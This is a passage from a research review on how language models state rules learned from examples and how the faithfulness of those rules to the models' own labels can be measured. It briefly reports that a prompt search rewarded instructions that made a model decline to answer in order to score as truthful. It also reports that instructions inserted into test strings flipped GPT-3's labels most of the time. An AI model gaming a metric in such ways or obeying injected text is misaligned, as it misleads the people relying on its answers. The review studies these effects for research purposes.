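3. Put each candidate rule in front of each input in the batch, without the other examples, and let the model produce an output.
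4. Score each rule by its share of correct outputs, and discard all but the best.
5. Return to step 2 with the surviving rules and a new batch. Optionally, first ask the model to write variations on the survivors.
6. When few rules are left, score them on all the examples and return the winner.

Suppose the task is to give opposites and the candidate rules include "Reverse the input" and "Write a word that means the opposite". For the input "won", the first rule yields "now" and the second yields "lost", so only the second scores a point. Discarding weak rules early saves many model calls. Testing 50 rules on 100 examples takes 5,000 calls, while testing all 50 on ten examples and only the best ten on the other 90 takes 500 + 900 = 1,400.

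Zhou and colleagues ran the search on the same 24 tasks, using InstructGPT throughout. The winning rules did at least as well as human instructions on every task. Their average score over the middle half of the tasks was 0.810, against 0.749 for the human instructions. Asking once and keeping the answer, as Honovich and colleagues had done, was worse on every task, so the improvement came from the search rather than a stronger model. The winning rule's accuracy rose with the number of candidates, though with diminishing gains, and reached human level at about 64 candidates. Writing variations on the surviving candidates improved the average candidate but usually left the best one unchanged.

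Other methods vary these steps. *iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) scores each rule by the probability the model assigns to the correct outputs when given that rule, so a rule that nearly works gets partial credit. It then cuts each of the best rules off at a random word and has the model write a new ending. For example, "Combine the numbers" might become "Combine both arguments". With GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked rule contained a correct keyword in 60% of the arithmetic tasks, compared with 3% when the model was simply asked for the rule. On the instruction induction tasks, the figures were 28% and 1%.

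Singh and colleagues also note that any search of this kind will miss a correct rule that the model can't apply, because the rule gets a low score. The rules the search did find were of some use to other models. GPT-J's arithmetic rules gave GPT-3 an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 28.4% for no rule and 76.0% for the correct one.

To describe how two collections of text differ, Zhong and colleagues replaced the test in step 3. A second model looks at one text from each collection and judges whether the description fits the first better than the second. GPT-3 proposes 60 descriptions from samples of five texts per collection, and the second model checks each on 400 pairs. They tested this on 54 collections for which people had already written descriptions. Without the checking step, a smaller GPT-3 had a description close to the human one among its top five for 7% of the tasks. Checking raised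 this to 31%, training both models on examples of the job raised it to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%.

The method also found things that users of some datasets had missed. Researchers had used one collection to test whether models can recognise subjective writing, but the system described it as a contrast between film reviews and plot summaries, which is how its makers had built it. A later system, in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), adds a statement of what the user wants to know, which made its proposed descriptions relevant 31% more often. The model proposes descriptions from half of the texts, and the system validates them on the other half.

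Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, keep several candidate rules instead of only the best one. Their method, HypoGeniC, works through the labelled examples one by one and updates a reward for each of the leading rules. The reward combines the rule's accuracy so far with a bonus that shrinks as the rule is tested more, so a new rule isn't discarded after one unlucky result. The model then proposes new rules based on the examples that the leading rules get wrong. *HypoEval* (2025), which adapts the procedure to find criteria for grading text, also keeps rules drawn from published research, because the reward updates can undervalue them.

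In ExperiGen, a more recent system that Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) present in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, one language model proposes a hypothesis and another designs a statistical test for it. If long arguments turn out to be more persuasive, for example, the second model can check whether this is only because they cite more evidence. The first model then revises the hypothesis based on the result. Each revision is another chance to succeed by luck, so the system requires stronger evidence when it allows more attempts. With *T* attempts and the usual threshold of 0.05, a result counts only if its *p*-value is below 0.05/*T*.

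Across ten tasks, ExperiGen's hypotheses predicted outcomes 7 to 17 percentage points better than those of earlier methods. Data scientists who reviewed the hypotheses judged fewer than 5% to be false discoveries, compared with 20–25% for the earlier methods. One earlier finding was that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a speech in the US Congress as Republican. It fitted the data well, but Sengupta and colleagues found that the phrase is associated with whichever party holds the majority. Republicans held the majority during most of the speeches in the data, and the effect reversed in other sessions.

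### What the winning rule describes

The congressional example shows the risk of choosing the rule that best fits the examples. The more rules a search tries, the more likely it is that one based on an irrelevant property will match a handful of labels by chance. More examples reduce this risk. So do richer outputs, such as whole grids, because a wrong program will rarely reproduce several of them by accident. Wang and colleagues found only one program that passed all its examples and then failed the test. For yes-or-no labels, the experimenter should hold back some examples for a final check of the chosen rule.

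A prompt can also score well without containing a rule for the task. When Zhou and colleagues used Automatic Prompt Engineer to find instructions that would make answers more truthful, some of the highest-scoring instructions worked by letting the model decline to comment, which made the answers very truthful but not very informative. For arithmetic problems, the search found a prompt beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way", which raised accuracy on one set from 78.7% to 82.0% but doesn't describe how to solve the problems.

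Even a correct rule that passes every check may have little to do with how the model labels new inputs unaided. The search compares the rule's label *s*(*x*) with the label in the data, which comes from the generating rule *g*(*x*). The score doesn't use *m*(*x*), the label the model would give by itself. On ARC, GPT-4 produced a correct description for 49 puzzles but solved only 17 when it gave the output directly. So for at least 32 or so puzzles, its 64 proposals included a correct rule, which can't account for the wrong answer the model gave unaided.

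An experimenter who wants to describe how the model labels inputs can run the same search on different data. The model first labels a wide range of new inputs, including unusual ones, and these labels replace the ones from the generating rule. The score then measures how well a candidate rule agrees with the model's labels, and the experimenter can check the best-scoring rule on further inputs labelled by the model. Zhong and colleagues propose a similar use of their method, to describe the texts that activate a particular neuron in a network. A rule found this way is an outside observer's account, and any capable model could propose it.

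If the aim is instead to study the model's self-reports, the experimenter should keep all the candidates and count how often each rule appears. A rule that appears in 60 of 64 answers is the model's usual account of the examples, even if it is wrong, while the rule that wins the search may have appeared only once.

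## Scoring a stated rule

A grader can compare the wording of a stated rule with that of the generating rule, or apply the stated rule to some inputs and compare labels. Comparing the wording is usually quicker, but it can only show whether the rule is correct, not whether it is faithful.

### Comparing the wording

The easiest method is to compute how similar the stated rule is to a reference sentence. Honovich and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares two sentences using a language model's numerical representations of their words. They compared each stated rule with several correct descriptions written by people and kept the best match. InstructGPT's rules scored 44.4 on average. Rules from a second group of people scored only 60.0, although most were correct. Empty answers such as "Write an output for every input" gained points because they sounded like instructions.

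Similarity also misses small words, such as "not", that can change a rule's meaning. "Contains the word lizard" and "does not contain the word lizard" are nearly the same sentence but give opposite labels to every string. "Not a circle" and "a square or a triangle" look different but give the same labels if every object is a circle, a square or a triangle.

A person or a model can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. To test GPT-4 as a judge, Sherburn and colleagues compared 110 stated rules with the expected ones by hand. They drew the prompt's examples from 32 of these pairs, and GPT-4 judged about 95% of the other 78 correctly. That is about four errors, so the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 12%.

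Sherburn and colleagues considered this good enough to detect a large improvement in a model's answers, but it is less adequate when correct rules are rare. Suppose a model states the correct rule 10% of the time, and the judge misclassifies 5% of correct rules and 5% of incorrect ones. The judge then accepts 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% of the answers, and about a third of those are incorrect.

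A judge that errs mostly by being too strict would make a model look worse at stating rules than it is. *The Culture Within* (2026) used model judges to decide whether a response fitted a documented cultural norm. One judge matched 85.7% of 105 human annotations and was stricter than the human in 13 of the 15 disagreements. People almost always agreed when this judge accepted a response, but they accepted about a quarter of the responses it rejected.

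Model judges seem to do better on coarse questions than on fine ones. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared model judges with five experts. The judge's verdict on validity matched the experts' combined verdict 92% of the time. On a five-level score for structure, exact matches fell to 66.7%, though the judge was almost always within one level. The experts disagreed with each other about as much as they did with the judge.

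Model judges did much worse on legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges were consistent with one another, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). Adding a second model judge therefore doesn't replace checking a sample of the verdicts by hand.

People don't always agree on the reference answer either. For *Legal Rule Induction* (2025), three law graduates listed the rules behind sets of Chinese court cases. For rules taken directly from the cited laws, any two graduates shared 87% to 90% of their combined rules. For rules they had to infer from the courts' decisions, they shared only 55% to 57%. A judge that used one person's list as the answer key would reject many rules that another expert had found.

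An answer key is also a problem when the aim is to study the model. A judge who compares answers with the expected rule will credit a model for stating that rule even if the model labels by another, and will reject an accurate report of an unexpected rule. Sherburn and colleagues reviewed 200 of the 480 answers that models gave with examples in the prompt and found no accurate reports of unexpected rules. Every answer that differed in meaning from the expected rule also conflicted with the examples.

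### Running the rule

Execution accuracy avoids the comparison of wording. An executor, usually a language model, sees only the stated rule *s* and a new input *x*, and produces an output *e*(*s*, *x*). For *n* test inputs with correct outputs *y*,

execution accuracy = (1/*n*) × the sum of score(*e*(*s*, *xᵢ*), *yᵢ*) over the *n* inputs.

The score is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, though some tasks allow partial credit.

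This score measures the rule and the executor together. It equals the rule's own accuracy only if the executor does exactly what the rule says, so that *e*(*s*, *x*) = *s*(*x*). The executor that turned "life" into "lives" when told to add an "s" repaired a bad rule and so raised the rule's score.

A correct rule can also score poorly because the model applying it makes mistakes. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four models the correct rule and asked them to apply it to items with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. Without written reasoning, the models' accuracy ranged from 64% to 100%, while a simple program scored 100% throughout. The notation made a large difference. On rules that required at least one of several conditions, Mistral-Small-24B scored 64% when the rule listed the allowed levels and 97% when it used inequalities. Reasoning before the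 answer usually helped, but it lowered Gemma-2-27B's score on the same kind of rule from 94% to 81%.

An experimenter can measure these effects by running the executor with a rule known to be correct, and again with no rule. The run without a rule shows how much the executor would have guessed anyway. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes this baseline in its measure, the normalised simulatability gain. A second model predicts the first model's answers to related questions, and the measure reflects how much the first model's explanation improves those predictions. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the explanation has removed half of the errors. An explanation scores zero if it only tells the second model what it would have assumed anyway.

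Converting the stated rule to code ensures that it is applied consistently, but if the translator misreads the rule or corrects a flaw in it, the program applies that change to every input. Loo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 draft the code and then checked it by hand. Hiding the examples and the generating rule from the translator also helps, because the translator might otherwise resolve ambiguities in favour of the right answer. If the rule is translated twice independently, the inputs on which the two programs differ show where the rule's wording is unclear.

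Some rules are too vague to translate faithfully. "Contains an unusual word" gives no definite label to many strings, and an executor that labels them anyway is adding a rule of its own. Suppose a vague rule gives a definite label to 70 of 100 inputs, and 63 of those labels match the model's. A score of 63/70 = 90% ignores the other 30 inputs, and agreement over all 100 could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. The experimenter should report both how many inputs the rule definitely labels and how many of those labels match. The experimenter can also ask the model for a more precise version, but the model may state a new rule instead of clarifying the original.

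### Fit, equivalence and agreement

Once a rule gives definite labels, the experimenter can compare them with three things. In the formulas below, [ ] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | What the rule's labels are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the examples shown | (1/*k*) × the sum of [*s*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*] over the *k* examples | The labels in the prompt |
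| Equivalence | *s*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every possible input *x* | The generating rule |
| Agreement | (1/*n*) × the sum of [*s*(*xᵢ*) = *m*(*xᵢ*)] over *n* new inputs | The model's own labels |

Fit is a quick check for careless answers, but many rules can fit the examples perfectly. Equivalence is the strictest test of a rule's correctness, and a computer can check it completely if there are few enough inputs. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, seven attributes with three levels each give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible inputs, and eight give 6,561. They check every input where that is practical, and otherwise use a fixed sample of at most 4,096. If a rule is wrong on just one of 6,561 inputs, a random sample of 4,096 would miss the error 38% of the time.

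Researchers sometimes use a looser test of equivalence. Loo and colleagues count a rule as equivalent if it fits every label in a list of about 75 objects. Size, colour and shape have only 27 possible combinations, but a random list of that length leaves out one or two of them on average, so a rule could be wrong about a missing combination and still pass.

An equivalence test also gives a rule with a single error the same score as nonsense. Liu and colleagues therefore separately score which attributes the rule uses, which levels it allows, and how many conditions an item must meet. If the generating rule is "small circle" and the model answers "small blue circle", the separate scores show that the model found both relevant attributes and added an unnecessary one.

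These scores depend on how the rule is written. If the true rule is "a small circle", then "a small circle of any colour" is also correct, but a grader who counts the attributes mentioned will mark colour as an error. This may explain why, on rules that required every condition to hold, none of Qwen2.5-72B's lists of attributes was exactly right, yet 6% of its rules were equivalent to the generating rule. A grader can avoid this problem by removing conditions that have no effect and then scoring the parts.

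### Why two accuracies do not measure faithfulness

An experimenter often knows how accurate the model's own labels and its stated rule are. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the rule describes the model, because the model and the rule could be right about different inputs.

Suppose there are two possible labels. Let *a* be the share of inputs the model labels correctly and *r* the share its stated rule labels correctly. Every input falls into one of four groups:

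- *p* is the share on which both are right.
- *b* is the share on which only the model is right.
- *c* is the share on which only the rule is right.
- *d* is the share on which both are wrong.

So *a* = *p* + *b*, *r* = *p* + *c*, and the four shares add up to 1. With only two labels, the model and the rule give the same label when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement is therefore

*A* = *p* + *d* = 1 − (*b* + *c*).

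For the upper limit, subtract the accuracies: *a* − *r* = *b* − *c*. Since *b* and *c* can't be negative, *b* + *c* is at least |*b* − *c*|, so *A* is at most 1 − |*a* − *r*|. For the lower limit, add the accuracies and subtract 1, which gives *a* + *r* − 1 = *p* − *d*. Since *p* + *d* is at least |*p* − *d*|, *A* is at least |*a* + *r* − 1|. Together,

|*a* + *r* − 1| ≤ *A* ≤ 1 − |*a* − *r*|.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the same limits for any two decision makers, such as a person and an image classifier.

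On the rules that required every condition, Qwen2.5-72B labelled 83% of new inputs correctly (*a* = 0.83), and its stated rules labelled 63% correctly (*r* = 0.63). Agreement between the two could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.80. Out of 100 inputs, if the rule's 63 correct labels are all on inputs the model also gets right, the two differ on 20. If instead the rule is right on all 17 inputs the model gets wrong, both are right on 46 and they differ on 54.

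A gap between the accuracies proves that the model and the rule disagree on some inputs, in this case at least 20% of them. Without a gap, they may still disagree. If each is right half the time, they could agree on every input or on none. With more than two labels, the lower limit on agreement is the larger of *a* + *r* − 1 and zero, because the model and the rule can give different wrong labels to the same input.

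The experimenter has to compare the model's labels with the rule's labels item by item. McNemar's test is a standard way to analyse such paired data. It uses only the inputs on which either the model or the rule is right, but not both. If the two are equally accurate overall, each of these inputs is equally likely to be one the model got right or one the rule got right, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts.

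In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B's direct label was right and its stated rule wrong on 84 inputs, while the reverse was true on 18. The probability that 102 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, so chance is a very poor explanation for the rule's lower accuracy. This figure probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats the inputs as independent. Each stated rule in this study labels a batch of inputs, so one bad rule can cause many errors. But stated rules were less accurate than direct labels in all four models.

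McNemar's test checks whether the model and the rule differ in accuracy. Testing whether the rule is faithful requires counting how often their labels match. McNemar's test ignores the inputs on which they agree, so 102 disagreements split 84 to 18 give the same result whether there are 400 inputs (74.5% agreement) or 1,020 (90%). If the model alone is right on 50 of 100 inputs and the rule alone is right on the other 50, the test finds no difference in accuracy, although the two never agree.

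### Correcting agreement for chance

High agreement can come from a rule that says almost nothing. If a model answers True 90% of the time, the rule "always True" agrees with it on 90% of inputs without identifying a single False one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *A* with the agreement *E* that two independent labellers would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

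If the model answers True on a share *t* of inputs and the rule answers True on a share *u*, then *E* = *tu* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *u*). When *t* = 0.9, the rule "always True" has *u* = 1 and agrees with the model on 90% of inputs, but *E* is also 0.9, so *κ* = 0. A rule with the same agreement but *u* = 0.9 has *E* = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so *κ* = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the share of answers that one labeller would have to copy from the other, with the rest drawn at random. This interpretation holds when both labellers give each label equally often. A kappa of 0.44 then corresponds to copying 44% of the answers.

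A rule can describe a model well and still get a kappa of 0. Klein and colleagues point out that kappa is 0 whenever either the rule's predictions or the model's answers never vary. If a model answers True for 99% of all inputs, the rule "always True" predicts 99% of its answers correctly but has a kappa of 0. The test inputs produce too few False answers to show whether a rule can predict them. Choosing inputs so that the model gives each label about half the time fixes this. It also helps to report agreement separately for each label, which for "always True" would be 100% on True and 0% on False.

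Estimating kappa precisely requires a fairly large test. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend calculating the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing items from the results at random with replacement and recomputing kappa each time. If one stated rule covers many inputs, drawing whole rules with all their inputs is safer.

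Geirhos and colleagues apply the same formula to whether each answer is right, and call the result error consistency. With two labels, the observed agreement is unchanged, but the agreement expected by chance now depends on the two observers' accuracies. Correcting for chance matters most when accuracy is high. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items.

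For the earlier accuracies of 0.83 and 0.63, chance agreement is 0.83 × 0.63 + 0.17 × 0.37 = 0.586. Agreement can range from 0.46 to 0.80, so error consistency can range from −0.30 to 0.52. It can't reach 1 because the accuracies differ. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a general ceiling of (1 − *D*)²/(1 + *D*²) for any two accuracies that differ by *D*. For a difference of 0.2, the ceiling is about 0.62.

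Error consistency is useful because it reflects whether the rule reproduces the model's mistakes. But even a perfect match doesn't establish process faithfulness. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting algorithms can use different steps and always produce the same list.

### Choosing the test inputs

A correct rule makes no errors, so its error consistency with an imperfect model is always 0, even when their raw agreement is very high. In the earlier example, the generating rule is "contains the word lizard", but the model labels a string True only when "lizard" comes first. If "lizard" appears but not first in 20 of 1,000 test strings, the generating rule agrees with the model on 98% of the strings and "starts with the word lizard" agrees on 100%. On those 20 strings alone, agreement is 0% for the generating rule and 100% for the other.

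If *δ* is the share of test inputs on which the model departs from the generating rule, then

*A* = (1 − *δ*) × agreement on the other inputs + *δ* × agreement on the departures.

When *δ* is small, the departures hardly affect the total score. But with two labels, they are the only inputs on which a correct rule and a perfectly faithful one give different answers. A model that worked out the generating rule from the examples, with no insight into its own labels, would score 1 − *δ* for stating it. The experimenter should therefore find as many departures as possible and report agreement on them separately.

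A capable model rarely departs from its stated rule on inputs like the examples it was shown, so the test must include out-of-distribution inputs. In image recognition, for example, Geirhos and colleagues found that people and standard networks both identified about 96% of ordinary photographs. On line drawings made from those photographs, people scored between 61% and 96%, while the networks scored between 14% and 38%.

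Sherburn and colleagues altered strings of words by, for example, replacing "cat" with "gato", misspelling a word, or putting a space inside it. They measured how often each change led GPT-3 to give the wrong label. Inserting an instruction, such as an order to label the string True, caused a wrong label 92.9% of the time. Adding text formatting did so 67.6% of the time, and moving a word to another position 31.9%. The generating rule must be precise enough to label the altered strings too. Otherwise, a supposed departure from the rule may only be a different reading of it.

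Departures can also be random slips. If the experimenter selects inputs because the model departed from the rule on them once, some of those labels will change on a second run, and even a faithful rule will seem to predict them wrongly. A better method is to use one run to find the kinds of input that cause departures, then measure agreement on new inputs of those kinds. Some of the new inputs should also distinguish the stated rule from its likely rivals, even if the model labels them correctly. For the lizard strings, this means including some with "lizard" in each of the five positions. If the model follows the generating rule on all of them, high agreement shows that the stated rule predicts its labels, but not whether the model used anything beyond the examples to state it.

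## Stating the rule first and labelling afterwards

The quickest way to compare a model's rule with its labels is to ask for both in one answer. The experimenter shows the model labelled examples, asks it to state the rule and then label new inputs, and measures how well the labels agree with the rule.

The order matters because a language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Given only the examples *E*, the model's label for an input *x* is *m*(*x* | *E*), but after the model writes a rule *s*, its label is *m*(*x* | *E*, *s*). The procedure measures how often the rule predicts *m*(*x* | *E*, *s*). An experimenter who wants to know how the model labels inputs when nobody asks for a rule needs *m*(*x* | *E*).

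### GPT-4 and the meaning of "wudsy"

Loo and colleagues used this procedure with GPT-4 in April 2024, on the task in which people had learned the invented adjective "wudsy". Of their 112 generating rules, 34 are propositional, meaning that an object's label depends only on its own size, colour and shape, as in "blue or small". The other 78 are first-order rules, which can also depend on the rest of the group, as in "same colour as another object".

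For each rule, GPT-4 worked through 25 groups of one to five objects. The researchers gave it the correct labels for all earlier groups and told it to describe the rule concisely, make sure the description fitted every label so far, and then label the next group. This produced 850 stated rules for the propositional tasks and 1,950 for the first-order ones. The researchers turned the stated rules into code and ran it on the objects GPT-4 had just labelled. For the first-order tasks, they did this only for a random sample of 16 generating rules.

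They compared GPT-4 with a Bayesian model, a program that builds candidate rules out of logical parts and gives each a probability based on the labels so far. They treated the Bayesian model's most probable rule as its stated rule.

| | GPT-4, propositional | Bayesian, propositional | GPT-4, first-order | Bayesian, first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels that match the stated rule | 96.3% | 90.2% | 95.5% | 89.6% |
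| Earlier labels that the stated rule explains | 90.1% | 95.7% | 76.6% | 88.9% |
| Final rules that are correct | 44.1% | 82.4% | 0% | 22.7% |
| Correct labels in the last quarter of the task | 93.4% | 99.4% | 68.7% | 88.1% |

The first two rows of first-order figures come from the sample of 16. People got 93.2% of the late labels right on the propositional rules and 79.2% on the first-order ones.

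GPT-4's propositional labels nearly always matched its rules, but only 15 of its 34 final rules were correct, compared with 28 for the Bayesian model. A wrong rule often still gives the right label. For example, when the generating rule was "if it is a circle, it is blue", GPT-4's final rule was "rectangle or triangle", which mislabels only blue circles, three of the 27 possible objects.

The Bayesian model labels only by explicit rules, yet its labels matched its stated rule less often than GPT-4's did. Loo and colleagues attribute this to random noise that the model allows for. The model also uses many rules to choose each label, so its most probable rule only partly explains any label. The match rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a system relies on rules.

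Many of GPT-4's rules were long strings of features joined by "or":

| Generating rule | GPT-4's final rule | Earlier labels explained |
|---|---|---|
| If it is not blue, it is not a circle | blue or (green and not circle) or yellow (rectangle or triangle) | 100% |
| Circle or blue, but not both | ((large green) or (medium yellow)) circle | 71% |
| Same colour as another object | large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green)) | 39% |
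| One of the smallest | large or (medium triangle) or (small (rectangle or triangle)) | 35% |

The first rule is correct, though it could be shortened to "blue or not a circle". The last rule matches only 35% of the labels, so its opposite would match 65%.

Loo and colleagues think GPT-4 was stringing together features of the objects it had seen labelled True. This can't fully work for a first-order rule, because the same green circle may be True in one group and False in the next. Although the prompt mentioned that the rule might involve the other objects in the group, only 4.4% of the rules in the sample and none of the 78 final rules did. Loo and colleagues suggest that listing words like "another" or "all" in the prompt might have helped, but they didn't try it. A model that labelled objects by their resemblance to past positives would also write roughly this kind of list if it had to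 put its method into words.

People's own descriptions of their rules would make a useful comparison, but there is little usable evidence. The psychologists who ran the original experiment asked participants for their rules but didn't analyse the descriptions, which were generally much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying.

### Two explanations for the match

Loo and colleagues expected GPT-4 to use the right vocabulary, since the prompt was full of colours and shapes, but they saw no guarantee that its rules would fit its labels so closely. They conclude that the simplest explanation for this fit is that the stated rule and the labels both come from one underlying representation.

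The other explanation is that GPT-4 used the rule it had just written to choose its labels. Suppose that, without stating a rule, it would label a blue circle True because the circle resembles earlier True objects. When asked for a rule first, it writes "rectangle or triangle", and with that rule in its context it labels the blue circle False. The rule matches this label but doesn't describe how GPT-4 labels objects when it hasn't stated a rule.

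The 96.3% figure is little help in deciding between the two. If that rate also held in the last quarter of the task, the stated rules must have been right for at least 90% of the objects there. In a separate run without any request for a rule, 98.7% of GPT-4's late labels were correct. By the limits in the previous section, a rule that is 90% right and labels that are 98.7% right must agree on at least 88% of objects, however they were produced. Each stated rule was also tested only on the next group, about three objects on average, and not on a wide range of new inputs.

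The first-order result is more informative because GPT-4 was so often wrong. With two possible labels, two labellers who are each right 69% of the time and make unrelated errors would agree on only about 57% of objects. GPT-4's labels matched its rules on 95.5%, so they must have shared most of the rules' mistakes. The labels and rules were clearly connected, but this could be because GPT-4 followed the written rule when labelling or because the rule and the labels came from a common source.

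The fall in accuracy is some evidence for obedience. On the propositional rules, late accuracy fell from 98.7% without the request for a rule to 93.4% with it, or from about 8 errors to about 42 in roughly 630 late labels. On the first-order rules, it fell from 73.7% to 68.7%. If the written rule only described a process that was happening anyway, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

The fall could have other causes, however. Besides the request, the two prompts differed in how they presented the earlier labels. The prompt without the request showed them as the model's own previous answers in a conversation, while the other listed them in the user's message. Each list of objects also had only one run per prompt, and trouble with a few rules could account for most of the extra errors.

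In March 2025 Loo and colleagues queried the same version of GPT-4 again, with new instructions that also asked for a best guess at the rule before the labels. Late accuracy was 98.7% on the propositional rules, exactly what it had been without the request, and 69.3% on the first-order rules, close to the lower of the two earlier figures. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime, so this doesn't show that the request is harmless. But it does mean that asking for a rule needn't lower accuracy on the easier tasks.

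A more direct test is to change the written rule and see whether the label changes too. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a version of this test for explanations in general. The model first answers a question with its own explanation in view. It then edits the explanation as little as possible to support a different answer, and answers the question again in a new session with the edited text. If the model now gives the answer that the edited text supports, the original explanation counts as faithful.

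For "wudsy", the experimenter could change "blue or small" to "blue or large" and see whether the model then labels a large green circle True. If it did, the written rule would control the labels that follow it. That would support the obedience explanation, but it is odd to count it as faithfulness, because a model that follows any rule it is given would pass with a rule it had never used. If the labels stayed the same, the model would be getting them from something other than the text of the rule.

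### How writing first changes the labels

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that writing changes later answers. It tested 16 models on nine sets of puzzles in which a definite rule connects inputs and outputs. The models either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). On average, direct answers were right about 30% of the time and answers after reasoning about 25%. The gap was largest on puzzles made of symbols, and it widened with more examples on the two sets where the researchers varied the number.

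They suspected that reasoning lowered accuracy partly by separating the examples from the answer. To test this, they had models first write irrelevant text, such as Shakespeare's sonnets or a countdown from a number as high as 400. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. They also moved reasoning a model had already written in front of the examples, which recovered much of the lost accuracy but not all of it. On two sets of puzzles, filler lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, even when the filler was longer, so the content of the reasoning must also have misled the models. In the "wudsy" task the stated rule was only a sentence long, so if asking for it did lower GPT-4's accuracy, a bad rule is a more likely cause than the added distance.

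The same experiments suggest that a model's answer doesn't depend only on the rule it has stated. In the MiniSCAN puzzles, a model must work out a small grammar that translates invented words. Zheng and colleagues tested separately whether models could find the grammar and whether they could apply the correct one when given it. Models succeeded at both on only 5.32% of the test items, yet they answered 16.65% correctly after reasoning. The researchers conclude that models often reach the right answer despite stating the wrong pattern, because they pick up the right one from the examples without putting it into words.

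They also sorted the correct answers that followed written reasoning by whether the model had stated the right pattern and whether it also got the item right when answering directly. Cases with a wrong pattern but a right direct answer outnumbered cases with a right pattern but a wrong direct answer by 3.6 to one on MiniSCAN and by 7.5 to one on puzzles with lists of numbers.

This is reasonable evidence that the examples still influence the answer after the model has written a rule. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the ratios, because a model can faithfully follow a partly wrong grammar and still translate some items correctly. If it has misunderstood one invented word, for example, it can still correctly translate every phrase that doesn't contain that word.

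The models in the main comparison date from 2025 or before and weren't built to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1, which was built to do so, averaged 26.8% on three of the puzzle sets. DeepSeek-V3 scored 26.5% by answering directly, using less than a tenth as many tokens. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) draws a parallel with people, who also do worse at some tasks when they reason in words. Two of its examples are judging strings from an artificial grammar, as in Reber's experiments, and learning labels that have exceptions.

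An experimenter who asks for the rule first may therefore be studying a model that labels less accurately than it otherwise would. The simplest check is to run the same inputs with and without the request, keep the rest of the prompt identical, and compare the labels one by one.

### Good rules, badly applied

A model can fail to follow its own rule even when prompted to follow it. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with GPT-4. For each puzzle, GPT-4 proposed five rules, a conventional program checked them against the examples, and GPT-4 revised the best one in light of its errors, for up to three rounds. The program and GPT-4 then each applied the final rule to new inputs. GPT-4 had the rule in its prompt but not the examples.

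| Puzzles | GPT-4 answers from the examples | GPT-4 applies its own rule | Program applies the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects switch on a light | 64.0% | 77.8% | 82.5% |
| Translating invented words (MiniSCAN) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 93.3% |
| Operations on lists of numbers | 65.1% | 65.8% | 71.2% |
| Small coloured grids | 33.1% | 10.8% | 18.7% |

The program applied the same rules more accurately than GPT-4 on all four sets, with by far the largest gap on MiniSCAN. One MiniSCAN rule might translate "siun" as BLUE, and another might use "mcneilt" to give the preceding phrase's translation three times, so "siun mcneilt" becomes BLUE BLUE BLUE. Longer inputs require applying several such rules in the right order, and one mistake makes the output wrong. Claude 2 did even worse, scoring 41.2% when the program applied its MiniSCAN rules and 4.0% when it applied them itself. Asking GPT-4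 to think step by step while applying the rule made little difference on most of the puzzles.

Qiu and colleagues say this shows that the model fails to understand its own rules. They point out that the program got every test item right in 85 of the 100 MiniSCAN puzzles, while GPT-4 did so in none. This contrast exaggerates the difference, because each puzzle had ten test items. A solver that gets each item right 67.6% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right in only about 2% of puzzles. GPT-4 also got most of the translations right, which would be hard if it didn't understand the rule at all. Frequent slips in applying the rule explain the result about as well as a failure to understand it.

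The refinement rounds also produced patched rules, somewhat like the long "or" rules. In one case GPT-4 began with "Remove the value 2 from the input list." After seeing an example that didn't fit, it changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contained a 6, and otherwise remove 2. GPT-4 tended to add such exceptions instead of starting again, so it had little chance of recovering from a bad first guess.

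The slips help explain why GPT-4 looked consistent in one study and unreliable in the other. Applying a "wudsy" rule takes a yes-or-no judgement about an object with three features, while applying a MiniSCAN rule means building a whole sequence in stages. Even simple yes-or-no labels can fail to match a rule stated in the same answer, though. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for labels and an explanation together, and the two often diverged.

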